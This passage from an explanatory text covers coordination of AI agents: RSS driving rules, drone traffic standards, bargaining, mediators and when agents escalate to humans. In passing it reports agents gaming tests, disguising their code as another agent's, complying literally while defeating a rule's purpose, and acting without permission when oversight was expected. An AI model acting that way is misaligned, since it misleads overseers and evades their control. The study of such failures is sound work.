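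*Temporal logic* deals with order and time. Its symbol □ means "always, from now on". Let r mean that the agent is reading confidential data and e that it is sending an external email. A strict rule against leaks is then:

□(r → □¬e)

The rule is that once an agent reads confidential data, it must never send an external email. An agent can send an external email at step 2 and read the data at step 3 without breaking the rule. If it then sends another at step 7, it breaks the rule, even if hundreds of other agents acted in between.

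Besides safety goals, temporal logic can also express liveness goals, which require something to happen eventually. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which must always avoid collisions but must also reach its destination. A car that never leaves its parking space could satisfy rules that use only "always" and "never".

Rules with "eventually" are harder to check. If an agent must eventually release a locked file, no log can prove that it has broken the rule, because it might still release the file tomorrow. If the agent must release the file within ten minutes, a log can show that it missed the deadline.

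*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses deontic logic to express rules for self-driving cars as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. Logic can establish what follows from these rules, but not how close to the next car assertive driving becomes aggressive. Setting that distance requires some physics and several choices.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of exact rules for cars that share a road without a common controller. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to proving safety by test driving alone. To show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and it would have to start again whenever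 it changed the software.

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Give way when necessary, even if you have right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

No driving rule can keep a car safe regardless of what other drivers do. If the vehicles surrounding a car on a busy motorway all steer into it, it cannot escape. The only sure way to avoid this is to stay parked. RSS therefore ensures safety only against a stated range of behaviour by others. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares this to a contract in which each driver keeps certain duties and may assume that the others keep theirs.

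For the first rule, the assumption is that the car in front won't brake harder than a set limit. The car behind must leave enough room to stop even if the front car brakes that hard and the rear car is speeding up at the time. The minimum distance is:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

If the result is negative, the distance is zero. The symbols are:

- v₁ and v₂, the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
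- t, the rear car's response time;
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b, the rear car's guaranteed braking, the least it will apply once it responds;
- B, the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the guaranteed braking is 4 m/s² and the hardest braking is 8 m/s².

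1. During the response time, the rear car travels 30 + 1.5 = 31.5 metres and reaches 33 m/s.
2. It then brakes to a stop over 33² ÷ (2 × 4) = 136.125 metres.
3. The front car stops after 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56.25 metres.
4. The rear car needs a gap of 31.5 + 136.125 − 56.25 = 111.375 metres, or about 111 metres.

While the gap is larger than this, the rule does not restrict the rear car. When the gap becomes too small, the car may do anything during the response time except accelerate at more than 3 m/s². After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. What the car may do therefore depends on the present state and on how long ago the gap became unsafe.

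*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the rules for following another car prevent a rear-end collision. The proof was written in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It relies on the front car being able to brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed rate. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so only those two moments need checking. The same argument is repeated for each later time the gap becomes unsafe.

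Under RSS, a car surrounded by others can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each of them and obey the strictest. This works because all of these duties limit acceleration, so a car that meets the strictest limit meets the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the method would fail if a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same moment. Spending caps for software agents have the same advantage, because an agent that spends nothing satisfies every cap. If the rules also require minimum spending, they can contradict each other, and someone has to rank them.

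### Parameters as policy choices

The formula for the safe distance comes from physics, but people have to choose most of the numbers in it. The table below varies the worked example while keeping both cars at 30 m/s.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 111 m |
| Guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² | 66 m |
| Response time of 0.5 seconds | 83 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 123 m |
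| No limit on how hard the front car may brake | 168 m |
| Rear car on ice, with guaranteed braking of 2 m/s² | 248 m |
| Both cars on ice, neither able to brake harder than 2 m/s² | 79 m |

For comparison, the two-second rule taught to human drivers gives 60 metres at this speed.

Raising the guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the minimum gap between cars by about 45 metres. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, one lane can carry about 930 cars an hour at 4 m/s² and 1,520 at 6 m/s². But a regulator that chose 6 m/s² would have to keep vehicles with weaker brakes off the road or make them follow at a greater distance. Someone has to decide how to weigh traffic flow against the interests of people with older cars, because a proof can't settle that question.

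The limit on the front car's braking involves a similar choice. A high limit covers more of the ways the front car could brake. With no limit at all, every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were already stopped, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others. The values could differ between human and robotic drivers, and between dry roads and ice.

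The same reasoning works for agents that don't move. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000 and have already spent $70,000. Their shared ledger updates once an hour, and one agent can spend at most $20,000 in that time. The other may then safely spend 100,000 − 70,000 − 20,000 = $10,000 before the next update. The hourly delay corresponds to the response time, and the $20,000 cap corresponds to the front car's hardest braking. If the ledger updated more often or the cap were lower, the second agent could safely spend more.

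### Current standing and critics

RSS has influenced standards, although no worldwide standard requires cars to use it. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page lists a 2019 Chinese industry standard that bases its definitions of safe distance and proper response on RSS. The engineering body IEEE took a more neutral approach in its standard 2846, published in 2022, which sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that any safety model for automated driving should consider. According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, the standard doesn't cover perception errors or guarantee that the whole system is safe.

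The group published an amendment in May 2026 that covers more scenarios and road users (IEEE, 2026). A guide from April 2025 explains how to apply the assumptions and find suitable values for them. The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. Companies that build or supply automated vehicles therefore vote on what those vehicles may assume about other road users.

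Researchers continue to extend RSS. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the guaranteed braking to the road surface and adds extra distance when visibility is poor. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the rules to driving services that do some of their computing outside the car. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies RSS's following distance to aircraft in urban air corridors, and notes that RSS's guarantee covers safety but not good traffic flow.

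An early review, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), found that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes better than the car in front. Suppose both travel at 30 m/s, the front car can brake at only 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², and the response time and acceleration are as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop short of where the front car stops. But the rear car gains 3 metres during its response time and another 3.6 before it slows to the front car's speed, so it will hit the front car unless it starts at least 6.6 metres behind. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the front car can brake harder. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for it.

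They also found that the safe distance depends heavily on conditions. For two cars at 25 m/s, it ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car had excellent brakes and the front car poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car was on ice and the front car had excellent grip. A single rule for the worst case would be unusable on a dry summer road. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories and proving a safe distance for each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognised the right category. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded this work and employed one of its authors, so it was not an independent critique of RSS.

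Other papers criticize RSS for what it leaves out. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that a car can't be sure of keeping its distance from a vehicle it has failed to detect. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects to how RSS assigns responsibility, because a driver who departs from the prescribed response may help other road users.

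### Terms that organisations read differently

Even an exact formula can mean different things to different organisations, which is called *semantic divergence*. The parameter b in RSS is an example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it as the least braking that the rear car will apply. Hasuo calls it the rear car's maximum comfortable braking, and Koopman and colleagues call it the rear car's minimum braking capability and describe the driver as braking in a panic.

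Two manufacturers can truthfully say that they use the RSS formula and still have identical cars keep different distances. If one enters the comfortable figure of 4 m/s² and the other enters the emergency figure of 6 m/s², the first car keeps 111 metres back and the second keeps 66.

Terms in office work are less precise than braking rates. A rule against sending personal data to "external" recipients may or may not cover a subsidiary, a contractor or another company's agent in a shared workspace. If one firm counts a customer number as personal data and its partner doesn't, the partner's agent may pass on a number that the first firm's agent would have withheld. Communication protocols don't solve this problem. Sifakis notes that standards such as A2A let agents exchange messages but don't settle what they should communicate or how to make their interactions reliable.

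Sterling addresses part of the problem by having a human expert write an *ontology*, a structured description of the things in a field of work, the processes that affect them and the roles people play. A language model then uses the ontology to derive the agents' roles and the invariants they must preserve. The agents in one system therefore share definitions, but two organisations may still write different ontologies.

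Before their agents meet, organisations that share a setting can check whether they interpret the rules differently. They could each decide separately which of the same hundred proposed actions the rules permit, then discuss every case where their answers differ. They can then publish the agreed cases with the rules, along with the units and method of measurement for every number. This won't reveal a disagreement that none of the hundred cases raises.

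### Incomplete rules and literal compliance

Exact rules also tend to be incomplete. The formula for following distance applies to cars in one lane travelling in the same direction. Junctions, oncoming traffic and cars changing lane all need their own rules and proofs, and Hasuo warns that the number of driving scenarios is huge.

Hasuo combines a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller drives normally as long as a proven safety condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a monitor switches control to the simple controller, which carries out the proven response. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the proof doesn't depend on it. In scenarios that no rule covers, the complex controller operates on a best-effort basis.

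A designer has to choose what an agent may do in situations the rules don't cover. A social law permits whatever it doesn't forbid, so the agent is free to act and may do harm. A list of permitted actions forbids everything else, so the agent has to stop, even if stopping does more harm than carrying on. The safer default depends on the setting. Stopping is usually safe for a coding agent, which can wait for a person to answer a question, but not for a car in the fast lane.

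Some gaps come from rules that treat several actions as one. For example, the rules may count writing and running a program as a single step, even though the program reads fifty files and sends a message. Kaptein and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest running such programs in an isolated environment where the rules apply to each operation.

An agent can also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies blocks a high-risk agent from taking an external action unless its path already contains a human approval. Read literally, the policy lets the agent send anything to anyone for the rest of the task once a manager has approved one harmless message to a supplier. The designer can prevent this by tying each approval to a specific message, much as AP2 ties a payment mandate to one checkout. An agent could still hide the important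 part of a message in a long attachment that the manager won't read.

This can happen without any agent intending it, because a system that searches for a permitted way to finish its job will sometimes find one that the rule writers overlooked. Deliberate evasion would be harder to stop. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan around the policies, but acknowledge that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

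Sterling points out that a system will enforce a badly specified invariant as reliably as a good one. For example, if the budget rule counts only money already paid, agents can sign contracts worth millions without breaking it.

### What proofs assume

A proof shows that results follow from assumptions, but the reasoning can contain mistakes and the assumptions can be false. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error that an engineer at a car parts company had noticed in the original derivation of the RSS formula. Checking a proof by computer guards against such mistakes, but it doesn't establish whether the assumptions are true of real roads.

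Koopman and colleagues list several ways in which the assumptions behind a proof about braking could be false. A boulder could fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes could. The road could ice over, or the rear car's brakes could overheat. The lead car could swerve aside to reveal another that is much slower and too close. There is also always some small chance that the sensors will give a run of bad readings, which no proof about braking can rule out.

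Proofs about software agents have similar limits. Sterling proves that the coordinating program preserves every declared invariant even if the agents' proposals are mistaken or malicious. The proof doesn't cover whether the program receives accurate information from outside, and people with authority can still approve changes that violate an invariant. Since real software contains bugs, Sterling recommends a separate layer that watches for the violations the proof rules out.

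RSS also has the advantage that a few numbers are enough to predict where two cars will stop. Nobody has a comparable model of a codebase, so although designers can prove exact rules about budgets, file access and the order of steps, they still need joint tests to find out whether the resulting program works.

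## Deciding who gives way

Two exact rules can still clash. A hospital robot that must keep right and must also stay a metre away from patients can't obey both rules when a patient is leaning on the right-hand wall. Two agents may also compete for the same thing at the same moment, and some, like Anthropic's three coding agents, have purposes that no rule can reconcile. Someone then has to give something up. People can decide in advance who that will be, the agents can settle it when they meet, or an arbiter can decide.

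### Ranking the rules

A self-driving car sometimes can't avoid breaking a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the company nuTonomy dealt with this. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h. A rule against hitting people might measure the energy of the impact, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes to reduce the impact.

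Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car with an obstacle ahead has four options:

| Option | Blocked? | Crosses the lane line? | Passes too close? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: carry straight on | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second |
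| c: go round | No | Yes | No | Third |
| d: go round more widely | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule favouring short paths ranks lowest. The lane and clearance rules are in between, and neither ranks above the other. Option a is therefore the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b breaks the clearance rule and c breaks the lane rule, so the rulebook doesn't rank either above the other. Option b would be best if the lane rule ranked above the clearance rule, and c would be best if the order were reversed.

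Censi and colleagues consider these gaps useful. Regulators could set the priorities that matter to the public, ideally after a public debate, and developers could settle the rest. A developer who adds a rule should put it at the bottom, because a rule higher up might reverse choices the regulator has already made.

The outcomes a rulebook ranks include everyone's actions, so a rulebook can also rank conflicts between agents. A hospital could rank delays to urgent blood above delays to clean linen. Under a complete ranking, however, the higher rule wins regardless of the amounts, so delaying blood by one second would count as worse than delaying all the linen by an hour. The hospital could avoid this by ignoring blood delays of two minutes or less.

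The ranking can also favour one party. In another example, a car can avoid the obstacle only by steering into an oncoming vehicle. If the rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That ranking limits the operator's liability, but a passenger might prefer one based on the risk of injury.

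### Priority between drones

Drones that deliver food, survey roofs and search for missing people share the same low airspace. The standards body ASTM set out how their operators can coordinate in ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021):

1. The operator describes the flight as one or more volumes of airspace, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time.
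2. The company that supplies its traffic service uses a shared directory to find other suppliers with flights nearby, and they exchange volumes.
3. Two flights conflict if their volumes share even one point and their times overlap.
4. A flight with lower priority must plan around one with higher priority. Between equals, the regulator decides whether overlaps are allowed. If they aren't, the flight planned first keeps its place.
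5. The supplier accepts the new flight once it has no forbidden conflicts.

Suppose a food delivery is due to cross a park at a height of 50 to 80 metres between 14:00 and 14:06. A roof survey then asks for part of the same park at 70 to 100 metres from 14:05 to 14:20. The heights overlap by 10 metres and the times by one minute, so the flights conflict. If they have equal priority and the regulator forbids overlaps, the survey has to start after 14:06 or stay above 80 metres. A floor of exactly 80 metres would not be enough, because the volumes would still touch.

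*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) has similar rules for zones that member states designate for drone traffic. Every drone flight there needs an authorisation. Special operations, such as police and rescue flights, have priority, and requests of equal priority are handled first come, first served. A service provider that refuses a request may offer an alternative. It may also change an authorisation during a flight, and must update or withdraw one if necessary to protect a crewed aircraft in an emergency.

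Neither system needs much information about a flight's purpose. The volumes show where a drone will be and when, but not what it is carrying or for whom. Only the supplier that draws up the volumes needs to know how the drone flies. This protects competitors' secrets but makes it hard to tell whether an operator needs all the airspace it has asked for. An operator could reserve large volumes early, like the assistant that reserved a table at every restaurant in town. ASTM's standard doesn't require fair access, though it makes suppliers log data that could inform a later requirement. ASTM plans to cover negotiation, fairness and the pre-emption of existing flights in a revision.

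If a drone strays from its volumes, its supplier publishes a new volume covering where it might go, and others must plan around that too. The stray drone takes precedence because it may be unable to give way.

The system is in commercial use near Dallas, where Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 drone deliveries in shared airspace in January and February 2026. Flytrex reported no airspace conflicts in a press release published by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), although both companies flew on 30 of the 31 active days. With no conflicts in 8,000 flights, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Flytrex did not report how often each company had to delay or reroute a flight, which would show whether the burden was shared fairly. Because both companies were making deliveries, the figures don't test priority between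 different missions.

The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that new participants in this federated setting receive a template agreement on data sharing and governance. ASTM estimates that coordinating plans before take-off makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray.

Coordination in flight is less developed. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) points out that current plans don't specify a radio channel, message format or authentication method for drones that need to coordinate directly. Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter also disagree about how much to settle before take-off, according to Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*.

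The final US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight is due by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it was still under review on 3 December. Under the proposed version, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, though not when using an airport. Right of way would then depend partly on whether others can detect an aircraft. The regulator reopened public comment on the idea in January.

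### Bargaining

Fixed priorities don't reflect how much each agent would lose by giving way. Bargaining can take this into account, but the agents need something to trade. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

Suppose two agents are dividing ten hours on a test server. If they don't agree, the first can get four hours elsewhere and the second gets nothing. If the first agent's share is x hours, Nash's solution maximises:

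(x − 4)(10 − x)

The maximum is at x = 7, so the first agent gets seven hours and the second gets three. The agent with the better fallback gets more. If the second agent falsely claimed that it could get two hours elsewhere, the formula would become (x − 4)(8 − x), and its share would rise to four hours.

Huang and colleagues tested how private information affects bargaining between language-model agents. A supplier and a purchaser had up to ten rounds to agree on a price. In one version, the goods cost the supplier 40 and the purchaser could pay up to 120, leaving a surplus of 80 to divide. In another, the figures were 70 and 150. When the supplier knew the purchaser's limit, its share of the surplus reached 56% in the first version and 68% in the second (prices of about 85 and 124). But more information didn't always help the supplier. When it knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry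 and had no other supplier, the agents in the second version almost never reached a deal. Each version was run only a few times, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Agents can also fail to agree on who should do an unattractive job. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, agents had five rounds to divide three steps of a project. When two of the steps paid badly for the time they took, the agents kept leaving those steps to each other, and the project failed in all three runs.

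Payments can sometimes settle a dispute over incompatible purposes. If one principal values a Rust backend at €9,000 and another values a Go backend at €5,000, the first could pay the second any amount between those figures to give way, and both would be better off than if the Go rewrite went ahead. But an agent shouldn't make such a deal unless its principal has authorised it to spend the money or abandon the job.

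### Binding contracts

Sometimes an agreement would benefit both agents, but each would gain by breaking it. Suppose two agents share a job queue like the one in Anthropic's experiment. Each can wait its turn or flood the queue with requests. In the invented payoffs below, agent 1's result comes first.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1 floods** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

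Each agent does better by flooding, whatever the other does, so both flood and get 1. If they first sign a contract under which an agent that floods pays the other 2, flooding against an agent that waits yields 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from waiting. Waiting against an agent that floods yields 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from flooding back. Each agent then does best by waiting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

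The contract works only if someone can identify who flooded the queue and can collect the payment. The agents must also have authority to commit their principals to it. If agents can disguise their programs as another agent's, as some of Anthropic's coding agents did, the wrong principal may have to pay.

### Programs that read each other's code

Agents can sometimes reach the same result without payments if each can inspect the other's program. Moshe Tennenholtz, one of the originators of social laws, called this *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each principal submits a program that receives the other's source code as input. In the queue example, both could submit this one:

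*If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, flood.*

Both programs then wait and each principal gets 3. A principal that submits any other program faces an opponent that floods, so it gets at most 1. Neither principal can gain by changing its program, even if the agents will never meet again.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. The outcome can be unequal. For example, if agent 1 flooded half the time and agent 2 always waited, they would average 3.5 and 1.5. Agent 2 would have no reason to change its program, because 1.5 is better than 1. Two programs that always flood are also in equilibrium, so the principals still have to arrive at a good pair.

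The identity test is fragile, because adding a blank line to one program would make both flood. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. They also designed programs that usually simulate the other and copy what it does. The simulated program might simulate the first in turn, and this could go on forever. To prevent that, the program has a small chance at each level of cooperating without running a simulation.

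All these designs require proof that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. They suit short programs better than language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of parameters as well as their instructions, tools and memory. Two language-model agents could leave the decision to short programs that both can read, provided neither can act except as the programs decide. Publishing the code might also reveal what a principal would accept.

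### Agreement without negotiation

Copies of the same model may reach the same decision without seeing each other's code. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with two to six simulated robots on a 20-by-20 grid. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the last one had to arrive as early as possible. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. When robots chose the same goal, each separately asked its own copy of the model which of them should have it. If the answers differed, the robots waited a step and tried again, and if they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

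In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A fixed rule that favours the lower-numbered robot gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 has to go to H and the team finishes after 8 steps. If both robots instead name robot 2 as the one to take G, robot 1 goes to H and the team finishes after 5 steps.

Across 3,500 trials on seven models, the robots had 8,511 conflicts. First-round agreement ranged from 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0% for Gemma 4 12B, and five of the models agreed more than 90% of the time. With every model, the team finished sooner on average than with the fixed rule, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. The team failed to finish in 9 trials, down from 37.

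The robots shared one aim, so these were cases of interference. They also ran on identical models and had that information. Because they all had the same table of distances, a short ordinary program could have calculated the best choice, and every copy of it would have given the same answer. The method is more useful when the shared information is hard to put into a formula. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test agents with different purposes, which would have a reason to name themselves.

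### Mediators and fixed procedures

A power-grid study tested agents whose aims did conflict. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, gave two Claude agents control of the same diesel generators and batteries in a simulated network. In the evening hour that they studied, the cost agent wanted to run the generators at full power and discharge the batteries. The resilience agent wanted to save the diesel and charge the batteries. Neither had to reveal how it valued the outcomes. The researchers compared three methods over 20 trials:

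- *Direct negotiation*: the agents exchanged offers.
- *Mediation*: a third language-model agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises.
- *A fixed procedure*: ordinary software calculated a weighted average of the proposals in each round. If the agents hadn't agreed after ten rounds, the last average became the decision.

The fixed procedure gives more weight to an agent that makes concessions. Its formulas are:

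c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

wᵢ = (distance from agent i's opening proposal to the last compromise) ÷ (distance from its current proposal to that compromise)

Here c is the new compromise, and xᵢ and wᵢ are agent i's current proposal and its weight. In the first round both weights are 1. Suppose the agents are choosing one battery's setting and open at +10 and −10, so the first compromise is 0. If they then offer +4 and −8, their weights are 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 and 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The new compromise is still (2.5 × 4 − 1.25 × 8) ÷ 3.75 = 0. With a single setting, each agent's extra weight cancels its concession. With several settings, an agent can concede on one that matters less to it and keep its influence over another. In the trials, the cost agent gave up most of the diesel power and held out for discharging the batteries.

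The table shows average success, where 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the midpoint for both agents. Direct negotiation reached the Pareto frontier, but its results varied widely from trial to trial and often favoured one side. According to Poudel and colleagues, adding structure made the results fairer and more consistent but less efficient. The gap between the agents' average results was larger with the mediator (0.12) than in direct negotiation (0.07), but averages can hide unfairness when deals favour different sides in different trials.

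The study provides less evidence about speed. Poudel and colleagues give details of only one trial of each method. In those trials, the agents agreed after 5 rounds of direct negotiation and 9 rounds of mediation. Under the fixed procedure, they had not agreed after 10 rounds because the resilience agent refused to switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The instructions also pushed the agents to agree by warning them that they would not be considered in future if they failed.

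An agent could manipulate the fixed procedure by opening with an extreme proposal. If the first agent had opened at +20, the first compromise would have been +5. In the study, each agent took its opening proposal from an optimisation tool, so it had little opportunity to do this.

### Agents with incompatible norms

Norms may leave less room for compromise than generators and batteries, which have many intermediate settings. Huang and colleagues had three agents plan a festival for communities with different customs. One wanted a large performance at midday, while another required complete silence then. The second also wanted people to remove their shoes in sacred areas, but the third insisted on footwear for safety. After each of ten rounds, a fourth agent summarised the positions and scored the group's progress, with 8 out of 10 counting as success.

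Without mediation, two of three runs kept scoring near 5, and the third scored above 8 only at times in the later rounds. In one run, the first agent offered to move its performance to 11:00, but the group still didn't settle on a plan. The researchers then told the summarising agent to propose compromises as well. All three runs improved by the second or third round, then scored mostly between 9 and 10.

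Huang and colleagues describe the failures as a lack of an arbitrator, but the fourth agent could not decide anything, so it was a mediator. It also scored the plans it had helped to write, which could have inflated the results. Still, its proposals show how mediation can help when rules conflict but the purposes behind them don't. It suggested replacing the footwear rule with safe flooring and a controlled perimeter, which would meet the third community's need for safety without shoes on sacred ground. A mediator can find such solutions when they exist, but someone has to decide when they don't, as with three permanent rewrites of one backend.

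### Choosing an arbiter

A language model can act as an arbiter, but the number of agents on each side may sway it. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a moderator had to choose between two remedies for a faulty phone. The moderator and three agents acting as engineers initially favoured the correct remedy, while seven agents acting as analysts favoured the wrong one. In all four runs, the moderator ended up choosing the majority's remedy. A principal could exploit this by sending more agents, so an arbiter should hear one submission from each principal.

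Agents may also defer too readily to authority. Huang and colleagues set up a chain of medical agents in which a senior clinician recommended the wrong treatment. When the researchers told the later agents that the clinician was highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, but without that description it was right in all ten. An arbiter should therefore give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, so that agents can report evidence it has missed.

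Any arbiter should also choose the test itself, because agents may look for measures that favour them, as the Rust agent did in Anthropic's performance contests.

| Route | Speed | Fairness | Information needed | How an agent could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked priority | Immediate | The same agents may always lose | Each agent's rank and plan | Claim a higher rank |
| First come, first served | Immediate | Favours those who plan early | Plans only | Reserve too much, too early |
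| Bargaining or contracts | Several rounds | Favours the agent with the better fallback | What each side would accept | Exaggerate its fallback |
| Programs that read each other | Immediate once written | Can sustain unequal outcomes | Source code | Run different code from the code it shows |
| Mediator or fixed procedure | Several rounds | More consistent than direct negotiation in the grid study | Proposals, but not the reasons for them | Open with an extreme demand |
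| Human arbiter | Minutes to days | Can consider what the rules leave out | Both purposes and the reasons for them | Give a one-sided account |

A shared setting will usually need several of these methods. Drones need priorities set before take-off because they have no time to bargain in the air, while two coding agents may have time to negotiate for an hour or message a manager. If agents repeatedly conflict over the same resource, they may need a rota so that the same agent doesn't always lose.

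### When an agent should stop and ask

An agent should refer a conflict to a person in any of these cases:

- It has found no arrangement that would let both agents finish.
- Giving way would mean abandoning or changing its principal's goal.
- Its next step could destroy another agent's work or would be hard to undo.
- The rules contradict one another, or leave unranked a choice that matters to people.
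- New evidence contradicts the assumption behind its instructions.

For smaller matters, the agent can compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of waiting. If deleting a folder has a 10% chance of destroying €5,000 worth of someone's work, the expected cost is €500. If waiting an hour for an answer costs €60, the agent should ask.

Agents can't be relied on to do this unprompted. Huang and colleagues gave ambiguous requests to chains of agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One left unclear which of several towns called Springfield the traveller meant. The same model asked for clarification when it worked alone, but the chains never did, in four scenarios with three runs each. In a separate test, market news contradicted trading agents' earlier instructions, such as never to sell, and the agents changed course early in only one of 12 runs. Newer models may do better,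 but it is safer for the harness to pause the agent when one of the listed conditions holds.

The agents have to take the question to someone with authority over both sides. If each of Anthropic's coding agents had asked only its own principal, each principal would probably have told it to carry on. In a singular setting, the right person is a manager responsible for both jobs. In a federated setting, the operators should name an arbiter in their agreement before any conflict arises. The agent should state both purposes, what it has tried, the available options, and what will happen if nobody answers by a given time.

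Both agents also have to stop while they wait. In the advertising example from *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, an agent that expected the other to ask permission preferred to launch its own campaign without asking. The platform can prevent this by freezing the disputed resource as soon as either agent asks. An agent could then raise false disputes to block a rival, so the freeze should cover as little as possible and expire after a set time.

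People who receive too many questions may start approving requests without reading them. When the same conflict recurs, the arbiter can add its decision to the rulebook as a new priority, so the agents no longer have to ask. In an open setting, there may be no arbiter. An agent that can't reach an agreement there should leave the disputed resource alone if it safely can, and tell its principal that the job is unfinished.

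## Getting agents to keep the rules

A ranking, a contract or an arbiter's decision settles a conflict only if the losing agent complies. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) gives three reasons why an agent might not comply. It may never have received the rule because a message failed, it may have worked out that it does better by breaking the rule, or it may be deliberately irrational, like a computer virus. Language-model agents also break rules because they are trying to help.

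One remedy is to design rules that agents benefit from keeping, but some goals don't allow this. Another is to punish agents that break the rules, but violations can be hard to detect and penalties can be hard to impose across national borders. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also looked for rules that still work when some agents disobey.

### Laws that no agent gains by breaking

Some rules need no enforcement. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver gains nothing by switching to the left and risks a crash. Other rules benefit everyone but give each agent a reason to cheat. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each pair of payoffs, agent 1's comes first.

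| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

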